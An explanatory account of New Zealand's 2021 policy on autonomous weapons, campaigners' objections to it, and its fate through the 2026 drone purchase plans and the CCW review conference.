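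They also agreed to support international efforts to strengthen legal reviews of new weapons. New Zealand had treated these reviews as one of the main safeguards in 2019, but they were now to be only one part of its approach. MFAT explained why in 2024. Countries have no common standard for the reviews and no duty to share the results. It is also unclear how well a reviewer can predict what a weapon with autonomous functions will do on a given occasion. Unlike a rifle, which works in much the same way in the field as it did in tests, software that chooses targets may be used in surroundings that nobody tested.

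The last three parts were about where to negotiate. New Zealand would use the CCW's review conference that December to seek a "forward-leaning mandate" for the group of experts, meaning instructions ambitious enough to produce results. The committee did not say that the mandate had to be for negotiating a treaty. New Zealand would also remain open to other opportunities, and would try to lead a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups in the CCW and "any other credible fora that emerge". This was close to what campaigners wanted, because a veto in Geneva need not end New Zealand's efforts. But ministers did not commit New Zealand to starting a separate process itself.

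Finally, the committee noted that officials had set up an informal working group across agencies to work out the details. The Ministry later created a group that could also include up to eight people from outside government. According to MFAT, its members included Alistair Knott and Michael Winikoff, two of the researchers who had publicly argued against New Zealand's earlier position, and Marnie Lloydd, who had spoken at Peace Movement Aotearoa's forum in 2015. The group also included officials from the Ministry of Defence, the Defence Force and the police.

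### Why this is not a ban on all autonomous weapons

The New Zealand navy already has an autonomous weapon, the Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles and aircraft. In reply to an official information request, the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said Phalanx was the only autonomous weapon it used and had been in service for decades. In automatic mode, the gun detects, tracks and fires at a threat without waiting for a sailor to approve the target, because a missile may be only seconds away. Under the definition the committee used, a ban on all autonomous weapons would have required the navy to give up Phalanx.

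Phalanx is probably the sort of "existing acceptable" system that ministers had in mind, though they gave no examples. It fires at a narrow class of fast-moving objects around one ship, and the crew can turn it off. The proposed prohibition would very likely cover a drone that searches a town for several hours and attacks anyone its software classifies as a fighter. The operator of such a drone may have little idea whom it will attack, or why.

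Many weapons would be harder to classify. A drone that reliably recognises tanks in an empty desert might mistake a tractor for one near a village. The committee's wording leaves negotiators to decide whether such a drone fails the test everywhere or only near the village. It also doesn't specify the "ethical requirements", so it is unclear whether a weapon that predictably kills its intended targets could still be banned as unethical.

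The next year, Troath complained in *Australia's pursuit of 'killer robots' could put the trans-Tasman alliance* that the test was too vague to show which systems New Zealand wanted to ban or regulate. She thought this might cause trouble with Australia, New Zealand's only formal military ally, which was developing an autonomous aircraft called the Ghost Bat, large underwater vehicles and self-driving trucks. Allies know whether a submarine has a nuclear reactor, but they may not know which of their robots New Zealand objects to, and Troath worried that this would lead to misunderstandings.

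However, the vagueness was useful in Wellington, because a minister who named the forbidden weapons would have invited an argument over each one with the Defence Force and with any ally that was building it. In 2024, the Ministry gave the UN a more straightforward explanation for rejecting a total ban. It said that weapons which meet ethical and legal requirements may offer legitimate military benefits, and that a blanket ban would not "gain broad support at this time".

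### Twyford's case to the public

Twyford announced the policy two weeks after the committee met. His statement, published by Inside Government, was more forceful than the decision it described. He called a future in which people delegate the decision to kill to machines "abhorrent and inconsistent with New Zealand's interests and values". He acknowledged that, on the evidence, nobody was yet using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Murray McCully's office had given much the same point in 2015 as a reason to wait, but Twyford thought it was time to act.

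Another reason he gave was that New Zealand had successfully argued for binding rules on humanitarian questions before, and it was "time for us to do so again". He also said that the UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross, technology experts, ethicists and military personnel had all acknowledged the risks. RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021) reported most of this argument, including his assurances about defence partners and the technology sector.

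### What may have moved the government

Human Rights Watch wrote on the day of the announcement that the decision came "after eight years of pressure" from the New Zealand campaign. Readers would naturally take this to mean that the pressure caused the decision, though the words literally describe only timing. The global coalition, Stop Killer Robots, applauded the "long standing efforts" of campaigners in New Zealand. Both organisations had an interest in showing that campaigning works, since they were asking supporters in other countries to campaign too.

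Twyford had less reason to exaggerate the campaign's influence, and his claims were more limited. He thanked everyone who had taken part in the process and praised the "tireless work" of the international campaign "in making the case for action". He did not mention the New Zealand group by name or say that anyone had changed his mind. Thanking campaigners was also polite, since he had just promised to build a coalition that included civil society and would need their help.

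The evidence that the campaign supplied the issue and many of the arguments is stronger than the evidence that it determined the timing. Governments led by both major parties had put the issue off since 2013. Jacinda Ardern remained Prime Minister after the 2020 election, but Peters's party lost all its seats, Labour no longer needed a coalition partner, and Twyford took over disarmament. Human Rights Watch said that Twyford "deserves credit for driving the policy development process forward". This is more convincing than its remark about pressure because it gives some of the credit to someone outside the organisation. RNZ, which had no stake in the matter, wrote in 2025 that Twyford "got Cabinet to commit". The campaign's influence and the political changes of 2020 are quite compatible as explanations. A minister looking for a disarmament cause in late 2020 would have found one with an existing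 list of demands, a network of experts and a written promise that his predecessors had not kept.

Officials were probably already working on a policy when they commissioned the survey, since MFAT's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* dates it to 2021 and gives its purpose as informing the national position. The survey may have been more useful in Cabinet, where Twyford could tell colleagues who worried about allies or exports that the policy was unlikely to lose them votes. The Ministry also had a reason to mention the result afterwards, because public support makes a negotiating position look more likely to last to other countries.

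International opinion had also shifted in a way that made the policy easier to adopt. At the Geneva meeting in August 2021 there were calls for a binding instrument with both prohibitions and positive obligations, and New Zealand ministers chose the same combination in November. The campaign said that the Red Cross had outlined similar requirements. Campaigners had an interest in presenting this as growing support, and Twyford in showing that respected parties shared New Zealand's position. Still, a government reluctant to join the 30 or so countries asking for a ban could now support a treaty that left some autonomous weapons legal.

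Britain had heard the same arguments in Geneva as New Zealand but was not persuaded. On 1 November, a British minister told the House of Lords that the United Kingdom and its partners were "unconvinced" of the need for another binding instrument, because existing humanitarian law already provided a robust framework (Parallel Parliament, 2021). Peters had taken a similar position in 2019, but a fortnight after the British statement, New Zealand's ministers decided to support one.

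## How the campaign judged the policy and what became of it

### Three objections

Phil Twyford's announcement partly satisfied the people who had asked for it. Human Rights Watch referred to a "decision to commit to a ban", although ministers had agreed to ban only some autonomous weapons. Edwina Hughes called the policy "a good basis to move forward", but her campaign then described its shortcomings.

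The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged the policy against the campaign's own three-part formula for a treaty. Ministers had proposed to ban unpredictable and uncontrollable weapons but had not mentioned weapons that target people. Campaigners called a ban on those weapons "absolutely essential" and a year later described its absence as the policy's most notable weakness.

The campaign also objected that the policy contained nothing about a domestic law. Twyford saw his role as purely international, but other ministers could have proposed one. A law would mainly have affected the Defence Force's future purchases and New Zealand companies' supplies to foreign armed forces. Twyford had taken care to reassure both the Defence Force and the companies.

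Campaigners' remaining objection was to non-binding guidelines, declarations and norms, which they feared "aggressive states" would encourage to delay a treaty. Ministers had partly anticipated this, agreeing to support such measures only if they did not hinder binding rules later. But that condition is hard to apply, because a government that wants to delay a treaty will present its guidelines as a useful first step, and it may take years to show that they hindered one.

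The policy still matched much of what the campaign wanted by then, partly because campaigners had moved from seeking a pre-emptive ban to seeking a mix of prohibition and regulation. The table compares the policy with the campaign's demands in 2020 and 2021. The policy would match the ban campaigners sought in 2013 much less closely.

| What the campaign asked for | What ministers agreed in November 2021 | Result |
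|---|---|---|
| Support for a binding treaty | New Zealand would advocate one | Met |
| An immediate start to negotiations | A "forward-leaning mandate" in Geneva, and openness to other forums | Partly met |
| A general duty of meaningful human control | "Sufficient human control or oversight" of weapons that stay legal | Partly met |
| A ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control | A ban on weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough | Partly met |
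| A ban on weapons that target people | Nothing specific | Not met |
| Rules for all other autonomous weapons | Controls or positive obligations throughout the weapon's life | Met |
| A New Zealand law | Nothing | Not met |

### A weapon that works as intended

The campaign would ban a gun that finds and shoots people, however accurate it is, because it targets human beings. The ban would apply even if an army used the gun only to guard a strip of border that was fenced off from civilians, the software fired only at people carrying rifles and had made almost no mistakes in years of tests, and an officer could switch it off from a control room.

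It is unclear whether the Cabinet committee's test would rule out this gun. Ministers wanted to prohibit weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal or ethical requirements, and this gun is very predictable. MFAT raised a legal difficulty in its 2024 submission to the UN. Within moments, a fighter can surrender or be wounded too badly to fight. Shooting them is then illegal, but recognising the change takes a good deal of judgement. Engineers might solve that problem too.

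Whether the gun passes then depends on how the "ethical requirements" are read. It passes if a weapon only has to hit the people its commander meant it to hit. If a person has to decide on each killing, the gun fails, as does any other weapon that selects and kills people by itself, and the policy would already contain most of the ban the campaign said was missing. In 2024 the Ministry left the question open, writing that "views differ" on replacing human decisions with algorithms and that there were outstanding questions about human dignity, "including of the combatant".

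New Zealand's diplomats, however, mostly describe the prohibition in legal terms. In the 2024 submission the Ministry sought to ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war "and fail to meet relevant ethical requirements", where ministers had written "legal or ethical". Read literally, the new wording would ban only weapons that fail both tests, though this may just be loose drafting. Later that year a New Zealand official told the Geneva talks that the country wanted a prohibition on weapons that cannot operate within the laws of war and "appropriate regulation" for those that can. That speech, MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, mentions ethical issues only when describing other countries' submissions to the UN. Under this version of the policy, New Zealand would regulate the border gun rather than ban it.

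The campaign's rule also has difficult cases. A drone that attacks tanks will usually kill the crew, and the navy's Phalanx gun can fire at aircraft with pilots in them. If these weapons count as targeting people, the ban would cover much ordinary air defence, but if they don't, armies could still let machines kill people inside vehicles. In 2025 Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand asked for a ban on systems "designed or used to target" humans, which leaves the problem unsolved.

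### The end of the petition

When MPs heard evidence on the campaign's petition on 7 April 2022, ministers had already largely granted its request to support a treaty, so the main remaining disagreement was about the national law. The select committee that held the hearing did not normally deal with disarmament, and the petition did not reach the Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee until June. That committee had questioned officials about autonomous weapons in 2019, but according to the campaigners it chose not to hear from them about recent developments before it reported in November.

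The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots responded the next month, complaining of "a disappointing lack of understanding" and saying that in one section the MPs had apparently confused autonomous search and rescue systems with weapons. The MPs had not commented on the missing ban on weapons that target people. They also had not fully supported a national law, although every submission in favour of the petition, including those from eight organisations and individuals, had stressed the need for one.

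This account comes from the losing side and may be harsher than the report deserved. The campaigners acknowledged that the MPs had said national legislation and guidelines should accompany the international work. But a government can agree with this and still do nothing for years. A minister could reasonably say that legislation would follow once there was a treaty, as it had for landmines and cluster munitions. The campaign did not want to wait, and thought a law would keep New Zealanders from becoming involved in developing or deploying the weapons in the meantime.

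### The policy under a new government

In 2022, the Ministry set up its working group of officials and outside experts. It gave the group an initial twelve-month mandate and planned four one-day online meetings a year. The Ministry chaired the group and chose the outside members from people who had expressed an interest. Hughes was not a member.

Labour lost the 2023 election, and Winston Peters became foreign minister again in a coalition led by the National Party. Campaigners had reason to worry that he would abandon the call for a treaty, because he had argued in 2019 that existing law limited the weapons. But the government reconfirmed the policy in January 2024. Soon afterwards, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade described the policy, then a little over two years old, to other countries in Geneva as New Zealand's "long-standing position".

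This is the best evidence that the commitment was more than one minister's project. It may also have survived because it required little of anyone in Wellington. In a January briefing reported by RNZ, officials told ministers that New Zealand needed to preserve access to technology relevant to its security and to working with its partners, as long as humans oversaw it. Twyford's policy already allowed for this. When the Ministry said that May that a "blanket ban" would not be constructive, it was not retreating from the policy, because ministers had never agreed to such a ban.

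In early 2024 New Zealand also joined an American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It was the kind of non-binding step the campaign had warned about. MFAT called it an interim measure on the way to binding rules. In their 2025 submission, campaigners said New Zealand had endorsed it "specifically to be compliant with US military doctrine", and that states developing autonomous weapons were promoting "responsible" military AI to undermine a treaty.

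The campaigners gave no evidence for their claim about New Zealand's motive, though it fits the January briefing's concern with security partners. New Zealand kept asking for a treaty after it endorsed the declaration, so it had not accepted the declaration as a substitute. Their broader suspicion looks stronger. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) lists the United States, which led the declaration, with Russia and Israel among the countries resisting legally binding controls.

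The working group fared worse than the policy. In July 2024 the Ministry emailed members that it was pausing the group's work "due to resourcing constraints". It then admitted to RNZ that the only costs were small payments to the outside members. Tom Gregory, a member from Auckland University, called the payments "tiny" and said the Ministry had been silent for months before the email. In RNZ's *Killer robot advisory group shut down at 'critical time'* (2024), Todd McClay, the associate foreign minister, instead blamed disappointingly slow international progress. He and the Ministry both insisted their priorities had not changed.

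The Ministry was probably short of officials' time, because it had only a handful of disarmament staff and had to organise the meetings. McClay's explanation is less convincing, because ministers had left the hardest questions unanswered, such as which weapons fail the ethical test, and the group could have worked on those while the Geneva talks were stuck. In August 2026 MFAT still described the meetings as "currently paused". It listed the group and the 2021 public survey as its domestic engagement on autonomous weapons and mentioned no plans for legislation.

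New Zealand has been more consistent abroad. It co-sponsored a 2023 UN General Assembly resolution that stressed the urgent need to address the concerns autonomous weapons raise, and it endorsed the chair's summary of Austria's conference in Vienna in April 2024. It was a main sponsor of another resolution the next year, according to MFAT's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025). In that speech a Ministry official called for "effective multilateral rules and limits" but did not say they should be binding. However, she was covering several kinds of weapon in a few minutes, and the Ministry still states on its policy page that New Zealand seeks "binding international prohibitions".

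Ministers had promised that New Zealand would try to lead a coalition, but in its own accounts of 2024 the Ministry mostly describes the country endorsing, co-sponsoring and taking part in what others had organised. That support is useful, but campaigners who remembered New Zealand's part in the cluster munitions treaty had hoped for more.

### New weapons for the Defence Force

In its first few years, the policy did not require the armed forces to give anything up. In 2025 the New Zealand Defence Force still had only Phalanx, and said it had no broad policy on artificial intelligence because it used AI only for research and trials. RNZ had reported a year earlier that the Defence Force used AI to launch decoys automatically against torpedoes and missiles, so RNZ and the Defence Force may have defined AI differently.

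The government nevertheless planned to use more military AI. MFAT's *New Zealand*, a 2025 submission to the UN on the subject, says the Defence Force "intends to pursue the opportunities" the technology offers, partly to keep operating alongside its partners. It also calls it essential to keep "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons. Ministers had avoided that phrase in their decision on autonomous weapons, but it is easier to use about nuclear weapons, which New Zealand will never own.

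In July 2026 New Zealand joined Project Arcadia, an American-led plan for a battlefield command system shared by the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The Otago Daily Times' *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting* (2026) described the aim as matching the speed of attacks in the Iran war, while the office of the defence minister, Chris Penk, described an upgrade to existing communications. Arcadia is not an autonomous weapon, but if a command system speeds up attacks, people may have less time to check each target. This is one reason campaigners now want a treaty to cover more than weapons.

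Later that month Penk announced that the government wanted to buy long-range strike drones that explode on their target. The New Zealand Government's *Defence Force to modernise with strike drones* (2026) called them "human-operated, non-autonomous systems". News Wire's *New Zealand Defence Force plans to have kamikaze drones in service* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting, says that by November the Defence Force was describing them to potential suppliers as autonomous and hoped to have them in service by October 2027, at a cost of up to $300 million. When RNZ asked about the change of wording, the Defence Force said that decisions on using force "would remain under human direction and control".

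Both descriptions could fit the same drone. If a soldier enters the coordinates of a hangar and the drone flies there autonomously, a person has still chosen the target. Ships are harder to target this way because they move while the drone is on its way. If the drone loses its radio link and its software picks out one ship from several, it is an autonomous weapon under the Cabinet committee's definition. The Defence Force wants to hit targets on land and at sea, so suppliers may well offer drones of this kind. The Defence Force's assurance about human control would cover a person who approves every target, but it might also cover one who launches fifty drones and cannot call them back.

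Buying such a drone would not necessarily breach the 2021 policy, which accepts some autonomous weapons. It would be the first real test of what "sufficient human control or oversight" means for a weapon New Zealand is choosing to buy, since the navy had Phalanx long before the policy. Because there is no national law or working group, the Defence Force's lawyers and the minister who approves the purchase would presumably make that judgement.

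Nobody knew at the end of November who that minister would be. The final count in the 2026 election had left the three governing parties one seat short of a majority, and the government stayed on as a caretaker. News Wire reported that Labour had questioned the $12 billion defence plan that includes the drones. But that dispute is about defence spending, and Labour could cancel or approve the purchase without changing the policy on autonomous weapons.

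### After the review conference

Midway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the global campaign, Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The New Zealand campaign had put the number at more than 70 in late 2022. Because decisions need consensus, the extra supporters could not force a result. On 20 November the conference agreed only that its group of experts would keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

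New Zealand therefore has to decide whether to wait for the experts until 2028 or join other supporters in starting negotiations elsewhere, a choice ministers left open in 2021. In 2024 the Ministry already saw value in broader discussion at the UN General Assembly, which includes every UN member, while the CCW had 126 parties. A treaty negotiated without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind them. The campaign argued in 2022 that states should use a fast-track process anyway, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions.

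In their 2025 submission, Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand asked for talks to begin without delay, in a forum where countries can work constructively, with a ban on systems that target people as the starting point. They had widened their aims since 2023, and cited Israel's use of AI to suggest targets in Gaza. They now want a treaty to cover software that generates lists of targets, even where a person gives the order to fire, and to bind police, border guards and prisons as well as armed forces. They also want states to be open about how they assess new weapons with autonomous functions. The government's policy has changed little since 2021, so it is now further from what the campaign wants than when Twyford announced it.
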